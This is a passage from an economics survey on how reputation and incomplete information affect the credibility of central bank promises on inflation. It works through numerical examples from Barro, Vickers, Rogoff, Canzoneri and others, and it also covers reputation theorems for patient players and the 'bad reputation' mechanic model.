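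Now suppose people were sure that an uncommitted policymaker would cheat. They would take zero inflation as proof of commitment and expect zero in the last period too. Waiting would then be worth about 91, so an uncommitted policymaker would not cheat. People would therefore be wrong if they were sure of either choice. Their expectations can be correct only if the policymaker chooses at random, with odds that make them expect exactly 4.5 percent inflation in the last period.

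People must also be unable to observe the odds with which a policymaker chooses inflation. A committed policymaker never randomizes, so anyone seen doing so would reveal that they are not committed.

### The three phases

While the policymaker is choosing at random, expected inflation stays at (1 − r)/2 times the discretionary rate. The chance of seeing zero inflation is therefore (1 + r)/2, and by Bayes' rule each period of zero inflation divides the previous belief by that number. In the last period there is no future to protect, so an uncommitted policymaker certainly inflates and p is 0. For expected inflation to have the right value then, the belief must have reached (1 + r)/2. Working back from the end gives the belief needed at each date:

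αₜ = [(1 + r)/2]^(T − t + 1)

With r = 0.10, a starting belief of 0.10, and period 10 as the last, people's belief has to be 0.55 in period 10, 0.55² or about 0.303 in period 9, and 0.55³ or about 0.166 in period 8. The formula gives 0.092 for period 7, slightly below the starting belief, so the belief doesn't have to rise until period 7, when random imitation begins. In that period, p must be about 0.56 for zero inflation to lift the belief from 0.10 to 0.166. The table shows the full path if inflation stays at zero, again with a discretionary rate of 10 percent.

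| Period | Belief that the policymaker is committed | Chance that an uncommitted policymaker chooses zero inflation | Expected inflation (percent) | Cost of zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 4.5 | 45 |

For the first seven periods, both types keep prices stable and people expect them to. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which people cannot tell the types apart. From period 7, an uncommitted policymaker cheats at a random date, with a probability of 44 percent for period 7, 30 percent for period 8, 17 percent for period 9 and 9 percent for the last period. An uncommitted policymaker who has not cheated before the last period is certain to do so then.

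A smaller starting belief that the policymaker is committed makes the random phase longer, but the early phase of full imitation still occurs if the term is long enough. With r = 0.10, random imitation starts one period before the last if the starting belief is 0.5, three periods before if it is 0.1, seven if it is 0.01 and eleven if it is 0.001. These numbers don't depend on the length of the term, so in a term of a hundred periods, a starting belief of 0.001 is enough to keep inflation at zero for nearly ninety periods.

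Impatience has a larger effect. At a discount rate of 75 percent, if the public's starting belief that the policymaker is committed is 0.1, the uncommitted type would begin to randomise 17 periods before the end. At 100 percent or more, it would inflate from the start. The Barro–Gordon model with endless punishment has the same threshold, because one breach destroys trust permanently in both models. In that model, zero inflation is credible only if q is at least 0.5.

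### What a good record proves

In the worked case, people start with a 0.10 belief that the policymaker is committed. Seven periods of perfectly stable prices don't change that belief, because an uncommitted policymaker would have done the same. Yet people trust the promise completely during these periods. In period 10 they think the policymaker is more likely than not to be committed, but they expect 4.5 percent inflation. Early on, people trust the policymaker's incentives, which are strong whichever type is in office. Those incentives weaken as the end approaches, and people have to rely more on the policymaker's type, about which they know much less.

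Expected inflation also does not fall during the random phase. Each period of stable prices makes people more confident that the policymaker is committed, but an uncommitted policymaker becomes more likely to cheat over time, and the two effects cancel out. Barro called this result puzzling, and discouraging for anyone who hopes that reputation will lower expectations. When he tried a cost function in which people also suffer from misjudging the price level, expected inflation fluctuated slightly around a constant value but still did not tend to fall.

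Rogoff pointed out that expectations are different when formed at the start of the term, because someone forecasting in period 0 has to allow for the chance that the policymaker will already have been found out. In the worked example, that person would expect inflation of 4.0 percent in period 7, 6.7 percent in period 8, 8.2 percent in period 9 and 9 percent in period 10.

These doubts hurt the committed policymaker. From period 8, people expect 4.5 percent inflation and get none. The resulting fall in employment causes a loss of 45 a period, compared with 50 under discretion. In general, the committed policymaker's loss in this phase is (1 − r) times the loss under discretion, so at ordinary discount rates, keeping a promise that people doubt is almost as bad as making no promise.

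Discounted to period 7, losses over the last four periods total 152 under a committed policymaker and 114 under an uncommitted one, against 174 if everyone knew from that point that the policymaker was uncommitted. The uncommitted type loses less because it eventually springs one surprise. Both types share citizens' preferences, so citizens are better off if their policymaker turns out to be uncommitted, even though they would want everyone to believe the policymaker is committed. They are also better off, on average, if the pool of possible policymakers contains more committed ones, because the high-loss phase then starts later.

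The model also predicts an odd pattern of forecasting errors. During the random phase, inflation is usually 4.5 points lower than people expect and occasionally 5.5 points higher. A long run of forecasts that are too high is therefore weak evidence that people are irrationally pessimistic. Barro compared this to the "peso problem" in currency markets, where investors expect a devaluation year after year while the exchange rate stays fixed, and seem mistaken until it comes.

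### When a policymaker can prove the point

Barro's committed type can only do one thing, which makes it easy to imitate. In *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, Vickers (1986) studied policymakers who are all free to choose but have different preferences. A "dry" policymaker cares more about low inflation than about unemployment, and a "wet" one has the opposite priorities. A dry policymaker may therefore be able to do something that a wet one would be unwilling to copy.

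Suppose the same cost function applies over two periods, with a = 1, r = 0.10, and b equal to 10 for a wet policymaker and 4 for a dry one. Without concern for reputation, they would choose inflation of 10 percent and 4 percent respectively. If a wet policymaker could pass for dry in the first period, people would expect 4 percent inflation in the second instead of 10. That would be worth 60 to the wet policymaker in the second period, or about 55 discounted to the first.

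To prevent this, a dry policymaker must start with an inflation rate so low that a wet one would lose at least 55 by matching it. The wet type loses (10 − x)²/2 by choosing a rate x instead of 10, and this loss reaches 55 when x is about −0.4, so prices have to fall slightly. The dry type loses about 10 by choosing this rate instead of 4 percent, but gains about 22 from being recognised as dry. It therefore chooses deflation in the first period, and the wet type does not. In the second period the dry policymaker returns to 4 percent inflation, as people expect.

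This is a separating equilibrium. A dry policymaker causes a sharp but short recession by proving its type, whereas Barro's committed policymaker faces public doubt in every late period and can't remove it. Rogoff suggested that policymakers might prove they are dry in other ways, such as running a smaller budget deficit or appointing conservatives to run the central bank.

Some economists used the welfare results of Vickers's model to argue for letting central bankers keep their aims secret, since a dry banker who has to prove being dry will keep inflation especially low. D'Amato and Pistoresi, in *La Riservatezza del Banchiere Centrale è un Bene o un Male?*, found that this argument depends heavily on the cost of separation and on people's initial beliefs.

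Barro's model predicts imitation while Vickers's predicts separation, which is uncomfortable because the models are otherwise very similar. *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, by Driffill, reconciles them in a model where people are uncertain about a broader range of the policymaker's possible preferences. In that model, uncertainty still leads to low or zero inflation, as it does in Backus and Driffill's model and in Barro's.

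Rogoff attributed the difference to whether the tough policymaker is free to choose the inflation rate. A policymaker whom the law ties to zero inflation can't deflate to prove toughness, so an uncommitted one can always imitate it. A policymaker who merely dislikes inflation can deflate to prove it. Legal commitment is therefore a worse signal than a strong aversion to inflation, as long as people can't see whether the law binds. Real central banks are probably somewhere in between, since most laws can be evaded.

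### Many types instead of two

Rogoff built a model for that intermediate case. To get round a law against inflation, a central bank might have to challenge it in court, accept a penalty, or change banking regulations. Only the bank knows how much it would mind. Rogoff therefore replaced Barro's two types, one that doesn't mind breaking the promise and one that minds too much to consider it, with a continuous range of types between them. This also removes the coin-tossing, which he thought implausible for a central bank. Each type has a definite date for breaking the promise, and the outcome looks random only because people don't know the type.

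Policymakers with the lowest cost of breaking the promise break it first. Those with higher costs break it later, and those whose cost exceeds the gain from a full surprise never do. Suppose all costs up to a maximum are equally likely, and one policymaker in ten has a cost high enough never to break the promise. With r = 0.10, eleven periods and a discretionary rate of 10 percent, as in the worked case, Rogoff's equations give expected inflation of zero through period 6, 2.8 percent in period 7, 4.7 in period 8, 4.8 in period 9 and 4.9 in period 10, provided the policymaker has kept the promise so far.

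The first breaches occur in the same period as in Barro's model, but expected inflation now rises as the good record gets longer. The policymakers who remain would lose more by breaking the promise, and they break it only when rising expected inflation makes waiting less attractive. Expected inflation stayed constant in Barro's model only because there were two types. His more troubling finding, that a longer record does not bring expected inflation down, still holds and is slightly worse here.

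Another difficulty arises when there are many types and all of them can choose whether to inflate. Suppose people expect full inflation in every period, whatever the policymaker does. If the term is long, even a policymaker with a high cost of breaking the promise may prefer to inflate at once, because the alternative is a recession every year. The expectation would then be correct. Rogoff could rule this out only by assuming that some policymakers would refuse to inflate under any circumstances, as Barro's committed type does.

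### What a doubted policymaker should promise

Zero inflation is the best promise in Barro's model if everyone believes it. Barro noted that it may not be best for a committed policymaker whom people doubt, and admitted that he had not made much progress in finding a better one. King and Lu (2025), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, answer the question with a more modern model, which they also use to account for American inflation since the late 1960s.

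Their committed policymaker takes office, announces a plan that sets an intended inflation rate for every situation that might arise, and then carries it out. An uncommitted policymaker announces the same plan, since a different one would reveal its type, but chooses its intended inflation rate afresh each quarter. People see only actual inflation, which differs from the intended rate by a random error, so they learn the policymaker's type gradually. Because firms look ahead when they set prices, inflation and employment today depend on the inflation people expect next quarter.

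A credible plan lowers expected inflation directly, and it also lowers the inflation that people expect an uncommitted policymaker to choose. In King and Lu's calibration for the United States, the long-run target is 1.5 percent. If people expect inflation to be on target, an uncommitted policymaker aims only half a percentage point above it. If they fully expect uncommitted policy, the same policymaker ends up about 8 points above target, because keeping inflation down when people expect it to be high reduces output. A good reputation therefore brings the two types' policies closer together, even though nothing binds the uncommitted type.

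A committed policymaker with a poor reputation has a reason to widen the gap between the inflation it aims for and what an uncommitted policymaker would aim for. People can learn which type they face only if the two types would act differently. In Barro's early phase, both types behaved identically, so people learned nothing. King and Lu assume that random errors in inflation have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Suppose people's belief in commitment is 0.10 and inflation comes out exactly as a committed policymaker intended. If an uncommitted policymaker would have aimed half a point higher, the belief rises only to 0.11 in a single quarter. If it would have aimed two points higher, the belief rises to 0.31.

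Under the best plan, inflation is therefore lower when people have doubts than it would be if their beliefs were fixed, and well below what an uncommitted policymaker would choose. King and Lu compare this with a "naive" committed policymaker, who also chooses the best available plan but ignores its effect on what people learn. The gap between the inflation chosen by the naive policymaker and by an uncommitted one is the same whatever the reputation, so people with strong doubts learn slowly, and their doubts keep inflation hard to reduce.

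This advice resembles the deflation in Vickers's model, with learning spread over many quarters because people can't see the policymaker's choice exactly. But King and Lu's uncommitted policymaker cares only about the current quarter, so it never imitates the committed one to gain trust. A policymaker who planned ahead, like Barro's, might lower inflation along with the committed one for a while, and people would then learn less from the same sacrifice. King and Lu think their method can handle such a policymaker but leave this for future research.

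## When the public cannot see the policymaker's choices clearly

In the models of Barro and Gordon and of Barro, people know at the end of each year whether the policymaker kept the promise. In reality they see only inflation, which also depends on oil prices, harvests and how much money people want to hold, so inflation of 3 percent may come from a broken promise or from bad luck. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. King and Lu included such noise in their model, where it slowed people's learning about the policymaker's type. Imperfect monitoring also weakens the simpler threat of lost trust, because people no longer know when to carry it out.

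### Punishing a policymaker who kept the promise

Canzoneri's *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984) studies a central bank that must forecast the demand for money before deciding how much to supply. Nobody outside the bank can check the forecast. If inflation is too high, the bank can say it expected people to hold more money, and this may be true. If the public accepted this excuse every time, the bank could cheat freely.

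Canzoneri's solution comes from Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or that demand is weak, so the members start a price war whenever the price falls far enough. In the monetary version, people expect zero inflation as long as last year's inflation stayed below a threshold. If it exceeded the threshold, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then expect zero again. The bank must weigh extra employment now against a higher chance of crossing the threshold. Rogoff explains that a threshold set at the right level makes the bank aim for zero inflation.

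The earlier example shows the size of this loss. With a = 1, b = 10 and q = 0.9, discretion produces 10 percent inflation. We assume that actual inflation differs from what the policymaker intended by a normally distributed error. One year of lost trust could not enforce zero inflation even without errors, so the table uses two and three years.

| Typical error (points) | Years of lost trust | Threshold that makes the policymaker aim for zero (percent) | Chance that an honest policymaker crosses it in a year | Share of all years spent in distrust |
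|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 4.3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | none | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 13.6% | 29% |

In the first row, aiming slightly above zero gains the policymaker 10 per point of extra inflation. It also raises the chance of crossing the threshold, at a rate of about 13 percentage points per point, and crossing loses the policymaker about 77 in discounted terms. The gain and the expected loss therefore balance at a target of zero. The policymaker never cheats, but about once in every fifteen years of trust a large error pushes inflation above the threshold, and two years of 10 percent inflation follow. Average inflation is 1.2 percent.

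Raising the threshold for punishment hardly helps. At 2.5 percent instead of 1.5, the policymaker would aim for inflation of about 0.9 percent, and the chance of an undeserved punishment would fall only from 6.7 to 5.9 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent would make the policymaker aim for falling prices and still bring more punishments. A smaller error does help. When the typical error doubles, two years of lost trust can't enforce zero inflation at any threshold, and with three years, people distrust the policymaker more than a quarter of the time.

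Rogoff liked the model's implication that unrelated forecasting errors can produce runs of high inflation, but he found the public's behaviour harder to accept. People know that the bank would never cheat in this equilibrium, so a high inflation figure must be an accident, yet they suddenly raise their expectations anyway. The equilibrium requires this, because a bank that expected forgiveness would start to cheat. The best arrangement is also usually more complicated than a single threshold, which makes it harder to see how millions of people would settle on it.

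Canzoneri thought that private information would also limit how well laws against inflation could work. A court deciding whether a central bank had broken its mandate could not verify the bank's forecast either.

### Why a central bank might want to be hard to read

Canzoneri took it as given that the public cannot see policy clearly. Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer argued in 1986 that a central bank may obscure its policy on purpose by controlling the money supply less precisely than it could.

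Rogoff illustrates their argument with a one-period example and the usual loss function, π²/2 − x(π − πe). The value of surprise inflation, x, is either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the bank always sets inflation equal to x. If people can see x before they form their expectations, there are no surprises. The bank's loss is then 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2, an average of 1.

If x is hidden, people expect inflation of 1 percent whether x is 0 or 2. When x is 2, the bank sets inflation at 2 percent, and the benefit of the one-point surprise equals the harm from inflation, so the loss is 0. When x is 0, inflation is 0, a point lower than people expected, but the bank places no value on surprises then, so the loss is again 0. Secrecy lowers the average loss from 1 to 0 even though people forecast correctly on average. The bank gains by timing its surprises for when it values them most,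 as Barro and Gordon's policymaker did in emergencies.

In Cukierman and Meltzer's full model, x changes slowly over many periods, and people try to infer it from money growth. Imprecise control of the money supply makes x harder to infer, so the bank can keep producing surprises when it wants them.

The argument depends on what the bank dislikes. Frankel and Kartik (2015) point out in *What Kind of Transparency?* that Cukierman and Meltzer's bank cares only about the money growth it plans, so deviations from its plan do not directly harm it. A bank that also disliked accidental inflation would have less reason to choose poor control. Rogoff added that obscurity may suit a bank stuck with high expected inflation but would be a mistake for one that people trust, because in Canzoneri's model noise forces people to withdraw their trust from time to time.

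### Which secrets do harm

Later work distinguished between several things a central bank might hide. Faust and Svensson's *Transparency and Credibility* models a public that can't observe the bank's goals and infers them from results. Greater transparency about the bank's intentions makes its reputation more sensitive to its actions, so a burst of inflation does more damage and the bank behaves more moderately. Such transparency is generally good for society, but often not for the bank, which loses some of its freedom to surprise people.

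The same paper also finds, less intuitively, that the worst equilibrium arises when people can observe the bank's goals directly. Because people already know those goals, inflating this year doesn't change their view of the bank, so the bank loses its reason to hold back.

Frankel and Kartik worked out this effect in a one-period model. The bank sets a policy instrument such as money growth, m. Inflation is m − η, where η is a shock that only the bank sees. The bank has a varying inflation target and values each point of surprise inflation at γ. The public sees the instrument before forming its expectations, unlike in Barro and Gordon's model. If money growth rises, people have to decide whether the bank is offsetting a shock, which would leave inflation unchanged, or has come to tolerate more inflation.

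The bank's inflation exceeds its own target by

γ × (variance of the shock) / (variance of the shock + variance of the target)

Suppose γ is 4. If people know the target, they attribute every change in money growth to shocks, so the fraction is 1 and inflation is 4 points too high. Their expectations don't move when the bank loosens policy, which leaves it free to try to surprise them. If the target is as uncertain as the shock, people attribute half of each change to the bank's aims. Their expectations then rise as soon as the bank loosens policy, which halves the benefit of loosening and reduces the excess to 2 points. If people know the shock, the excess disappears. A bank should therefore publish what it knows about the economy, but may do better by leaving some doubt about its target.

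This goes against the usual advice that central banks should keep expectations "anchored", meaning insensitive to news. In this model, the bank is tempted to inflate if expectations never move. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the European Central Bank's old aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%" may have been usefully vague. But they defend vagueness only as a second-best remedy for a bank that can't commit, and it makes inflation harder to predict. When they let the bank's loss rise with the square of the gap between output and its target, a hidden objective can also make output and inflation less stable. An intermediate degree of openness about objectives may then be best.

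They agree with Faust and Svensson that hiding the policy itself makes inflation worse. Cukierman and Meltzer reach a different conclusion because the central bank in their model can time its surprises for when they are worth more.

### How much a patient player gains from a small doubt

So far the noise has limited what a reputation can do, but over long horizons even a very small chance that a player is committed can benefit that player greatly, as it did the chain store. This holds even when others cannot see the player's choices clearly. Game theorists usually study this with one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. Each opponent plays once, knows the history, and cares only about the current round.

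*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. With high effort, the firm earns 2 if the customer buys the expensive product and 0 if the customer buys the cheap one. With low effort, it earns 3 and 1. Low effort always earns the firm more within a round, so customers expect it and buy the cheap product, and the firm earns 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the expensive product and it would earn 2. This is its Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by publicly committing to an action in advance.

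Suppose customers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is a type that always makes high effort. An ordinary firm could imitate that type forever. A customer buys the expensive product if high effort seems at least 50 percent likely. By Bayes' rule, each time customers observe high effort, their belief that the firm is the committed type is divided by the probability they had given to high effort. A customer who buys the cheap product thought that probability was below 50 percent, so if effort turns out to be high, the belief in the committed type more than doubles. A probability of 0.001 can double at most nine times without exceeding 1. If the firm always makes high effort, then, at most nine customers will buy the cheap product, however many rounds there are.

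In general, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that if the starting belief is μ and opponents respond well once they give the committed action a probability of at least p, there are at most ln μ / ln p bad rounds. This limit does not depend on the firm's patience, but the loss from the bad rounds does. In the worst case, the nine bad rounds come first, and the firm's average discounted payoff is 2q⁹. This is 1.83 for q = 0.99, but only 0.77 for q = 0.9, which is less than the firm earns with no reputation.

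The firm's equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the payoff from this imitation. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If there is any chance that the long-lived player always takes the Stackelberg action, that player's payoff in every equilibrium is above a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as q approaches 1. This holds even if other types are possible, and opponents need only expect the committed action, not become convinced that the player is committed.

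The same count applies to inflation. Suppose people initially assign a probability of 0.10 to the policymaker being committed to zero inflation, inflation can only be 0 or 10 percent, and the policymaker always delivers zero. There can then be at most three years in which expected inflation exceeds 5 percent, and at most 21 in which it exceeds 1 percent. The count limits how many doubtful years there are, but not when they occur. In Barro's model, they occur at the end of the term.

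Short-lived opponents matter for this result. A patient opponent might suspect that the player will behave well only until the opponent starts to trust them, and no amount of good behaviour before then can disprove that suspicion. Many separate wage-setters fit the theorem reasonably well, but a single national union might not.

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the bound to noisy observation in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*. Suppose the customers are diners who see only whether a meal was good, which happens 90 percent of the time with high effort and 30 percent with low effort. If they are certain that the firm is ordinary, Mailath's formula gives it an average payoff of at most 1.83, because diners sometimes have to punish bad luck, as in Canzoneri's model. With a small chance of a committed type, a sufficiently patient firm gets close to 2 in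 every equilibrium. If it keeps its effort high, diners see too many good meals to go on expecting low effort. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit bounds for such cases using entropy, a measure of how far people's predictions differ from what they observe.

### Why these reputations fade

When observation is noisy, even a patient player cannot maintain a false reputation for commitment forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that if the player is not committed, opponents will eventually become practically certain of that. The theorem applies when the committed action would not be an equilibrium of a single round, no single observation is conclusive, and opponents could identify a fixed action from a long enough run of results. High effort in Mailath's restaurant meets these conditions,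 and so would a zero-inflation promise that people can check only through noisy inflation figures.

Suppose the restaurant's diners are 99.9 percent sure that it is committed to high effort, and think that an ordinary restaurant would put in high effort half the time. One bad meal lowers their belief only to 99.6 percent. A restaurant with a reputation this strong loses almost nothing by slacking for an evening, so an ordinary one will sometimes do so. But occasional slacking raises the share of bad meals over the years, and diners who remember the whole record will notice.

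The proof is by contradiction. If diners never learned whether a restaurant was ordinary or committed, the two types would have to produce the same pattern of meals in the long run. Diners would then expect high effort whatever happened on a given evening, so an ordinary restaurant would have no reason to provide it. If diners could observe effort directly, however, a single lapse would expose the restaurant, and fear of exposure could keep its effort high forever.

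The two theorems are compatible because they concern different stretches of time. Levine and Fudenberg fix the public's starting belief and then ask how patient the player must be. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and let time pass until the belief has fallen so far that this degree of patience is no longer enough. A player's discounted payoff depends mostly on the early rounds. With q = 0.99, rounds after the first 500 carry less than 1 percent of the total weight, so a collapse in reputation after that point reduces the player's payoff, as valued at the start, by almost nothing. The collapse matters much more to customers who arrive later and to anyone studying a relationship that began long ago.

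Many old firms and institutions do seem to care about their reputations. Cripps and colleagues conclude that something must keep renewing people's uncertainty about a player's type. Wolitzky describes two ways this could happen. The first is a small chance in each round that a new type replaces the player's current one, so people can never become certain and the payoff bound holds at every date. The second is that people forget. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, opponents see only the last few rounds. Their trust grows with the time since the player last abused it, and the player abuses it again once the visible record is clean, so reputations rise and collapse in endless cycles.

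### When the wish to look good does harm

A reputation that fades still helps for a time, but Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a case in which a well-meaning expert's concern for reputation destroys all the benefit of the relationship.

The expert is a car mechanic. Each motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the motorist gets a payoff of 1 from the right repair, −2 from the wrong one and 0 from staying away. A good mechanic has the same preferences as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

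If the game is played once, a motorist who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is bad will hire the mechanic, and a good mechanic will do the right repair. If the game is repeated, each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and a good one does so half the time. Motorists stay away once they put the probability that the mechanic is bad above two thirds, which takes eight replacements in a row.

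A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row now sees another car that needs a new engine. Replacing it earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, because no customers will come back. Doing a tune-up instead loses 2 today, but it proves the mechanic is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one, and it brings in 1 from every later customer. The mechanic therefore gives up 3 now for 1 in every later round, which is worthwhile if q is at least 0.75. A patient mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needed.

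The eighth motorist can work this out and doesn't hire the mechanic. The mechanic then loses all future business after seven replacements instead of eight, so the seventh motorist faces the same problem. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic. Eight honest replacements in a row would happen only once in 256 times, but the mechanic's response to that small risk is enough to keep every customer away.

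This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains that without this assumption the mechanic may sometimes find work, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as q approaches 1.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified the main conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and when they do, the expert has no chance to show them anything better. Any behaviour that would attract them must also sometimes look like that of a bad type. Doctors and stockbrokers can face both conditions, and so can the International Monetary Fund when countries decide whether to ask for its help. Letting customers see how the repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

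Some mechanics might be committed to honest repairs. In the example, motorists would always hire a mechanic if they thought the chance of such a commitment was above one third. But if honest and bad committed types are both rare, the honest ones must be far more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that forgetting doesn't help much either. If motorists see only a limited number of recent periods, a long memory still ruins the market, while a short one saves it only because motorists learn too little to change their decisions. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when customers also have long-run objectives.

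A central bank could face a milder form of this problem. If people can't tell a real emergency from an excuse, a well-meaning bank may refuse to allow inflation in a war or a financial crisis, when it would do some good, because it fears looking like a bank that inflates whenever it can. The problem is milder because people keep using money and seeing the inflation rate even when they distrust the bank, so the bank can still show them how it behaves. The mechanic loses that chance when customers stay away.

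## Why many outcomes are possible and what selects one

Barro and Gordon's model shows that low inflation can last without a binding rule, but not that it will. With a discretionary rate of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.5, every promised rate from 3.33 to 10 percent is credible. Permanent inflation of 10 percent is an equilibrium however patient the policymaker is. If people expect 10 percent every year regardless of the policymaker's record, a policymaker who delivers less causes a recession and gains no trust. Rogoff considered this multiplicity of equilibria the main weakness of reputation models. He thought many articles concentrated too much on the best equilibrium, and that a casual reader could miss how many others there were.

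### Harsher punishments and worse outcomes

The range of credible inflation rates depends on what people would expect after a breach, which the model does not specify. They could withdraw trust for longer than a year, which would make lower rates credible. Rogoff showed that they could also respond more severely, by expecting inflation above the discretionary rate for a time.

This is possible even though 10 percent is the policymaker's best choice in any single year. Suppose people expect zero inflation if last year's inflation matched their expectations, and 14.1 percent if it didn't. After a policymaker with a discount factor of 0.5 cheats, people expect 14.1 percent. Choosing 10 percent instead would reduce this year's loss by about 9, but people would then expect 14.1 percent again next year rather than zero, which would add a discounted loss of 50. The policymaker therefore delivers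 14.1 percent, which makes the expectation correct. The prospect of that year is just enough to prevent cheating in the first place, because its discounted loss of 50 equals the gain from cheating on a zero-inflation promise.

The table applies the same reasoning to other discount factors, again with a = 1 and b = 10.

| Discount factor q | Lowest credible rate if people expect 10 percent for a year after a breach | Expected inflation for that year that would make zero credible |
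|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 20.0 |

At q = 0.9, half a point of extra expected inflation for one year is enough to make the ideal promise credible. Below q = 0.25, no increase lasting a single year is enough, because the policymaker would no longer be willing to produce the high inflation required.

Severe punishments can support bad outcomes too. At q = 0.5, inflation could stay at 12 percent forever if any departure from that rate would lead people to expect 15 percent for a year. Cutting inflation to 10 percent would reduce the policymaker's loss by 2 this year but raise it by about 20 next year, in discounted terms. Inflation would therefore stay higher than under discretion, even though nobody was making a mistake.

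Rogoff used severe punishments to show how much the model leaves undecided, though he did not find them especially plausible in monetary policy. Anyone who argues that the public will settle on the lowest credible rate has to explain whether that rate is 3.33 percent or zero for a policymaker with q = 0.5.

Inflation could even vary when nothing else in the economy does. People might expect low inflation in some years and high inflation in others, based on a fixed pattern or an irrelevant random event, and the policymaker would deliver what they expected. A theory that allows all of this is hard to test against inflation data, and Rogoff thought it was hard to apply with confidence for the same reason.

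### A coordination problem

In the one-period game, a promise of low inflation fails because the policymaker would break it. When the game is repeated, a sufficiently patient policymaker would keep the promise, but only if millions of people hold the right expectations, including about what would follow a breach. No individual can create those shared expectations alone. Repeated-game models therefore, in Rogoff's words, "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem".

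The choice of equilibrium also affects advice about institutions. In another of his models, two countries' central banks are each tempted to inflate. A bank that inflates alone makes its currency fall, which raises the price of imports and makes surprise inflation less attractive. If the two banks agree to act together, they lose this restraint, people foresee this, and inflation rises in both countries. The same can happen in the repeated game if the public fails to coordinate on the best equilibrium. An economist who assumed the best equilibrium could therefore recommend an agreement that made things worse.

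### Possible ways to select an equilibrium

The policymaker could announce an inflation target to give everyone the same number to expect, as Barro and Gordon assumed. This idea has some merit, because once the public believes a credible target, the policymaker wants to meet it. But lower expected inflation reduces the policymaker's loss even if the policymaker plans to break the promise, so one who planned to cheat would make the same announcement. Rogoff was "extremely uncomfortable" with the idea and expected the public to ignore statements not backed by concrete measures.

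A government could make its promises credible by tying them to something else it values. Rogoff's example is a fixed exchange rate whose abandonment would cause a tariff agreement to collapse. This may well work, but it changes the game by adding an outside penalty, so the government no longer relies on reputation alone.

Another approach restricts how people form expectations. Rogoff disliked the sudden jump in expected inflation after even a tiny breach, so he suggested requiring expected inflation to change smoothly with actual inflation. This might rule out many equilibria, but he could not justify the requirement rigorously and warned that it might rule out the good ones too.

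In the running example, suppose people expect zero inflation and the policymaker delivers 0.1 percent. The policymaker gains about 1 from the surprise. If people respond by expecting 0.1 percent the next year, and get it, the harm is only 0.005, because very low inflation does little damage. A mild response that ends after a year therefore cannot deter a small breach. Expectations that adjust smoothly could deter small breaches only if each one led to a rise in inflation that lasted or grew. The sudden jump in expectations, however implausible, stops the policymaker from cheating a little at a time.

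Doubt about the policymaker's type can reduce the possible outcomes to one. Barro's 1986 model has a single equilibrium for any given starting belief that the policymaker is committed. But the outcome depends on that belief, which the model takes as given. Rogoff wanted a theory of how such beliefs develop from one government to the next. The outcome also depends on whether people think a tough policymaker is free to deflate, as in Vickers's model. The analyst therefore has to choose the public's beliefs instead of an equilibrium, and has about as little evidence for that choice.

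Rogoff described two extreme reactions to these results. Some economists held that time inconsistency is not a serious problem if governments care enough about the future, and that binding them is unwise because nobody can foresee every situation. Others treated all the equilibria as equally likely, and some of them wanted constitutional limits on monetary policy. Rogoff accepted that caring about their reputation probably restrains governments to some degree, but he concluded that it was too soon to say that reputation had seriously weakened the case for legal limits. In the working-paper version, he added that uncertainty about which equilibrium other people are playing may be an important drawback of institutions that leave policymakers largely unconstrained.

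### Describing every outcome that can last

Economists can also ask which outcomes are possible instead of looking for a single prediction. Kehoe and Chari did this for taxes on savings. In each period of their model, people first decide how much to save, then the government sets taxes on capital and labour, and then people decide how much to work. If capital earns 25 percent, a government that could commit would tax capital and its return at 20 percent. Savers would get back exactly what they had put in and would be willing to save everything they could. At any higher rate, they would save nothing.

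In one equilibrium without commitment, the government taxes capital at 100 percent and labour heavily in every period, and people never save. Kehoe and Chari proved that no equilibrium is worse. Whatever people have saved, the government can do at least as well for them as if they had saved nothing, so no threat is harsher than a permanent end to saving. In the monetary example, expected inflation can rise above the discretionary rate, so equilibria worse than repeated discretion are possible.

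Knowing the worst equilibrium makes it easy to test any proposed path of taxes and savings. First, households must be choosing what is best for them given the taxes, and the government's budget must balance. Second, at every date the government must prefer continuing on the path to taking its largest possible one-time gain and then living with no saving forever. A path can last if and only if it passes both tests. If the government discounts the future only slightly, both the full-commitment outcome and the outcome with no saving pass.

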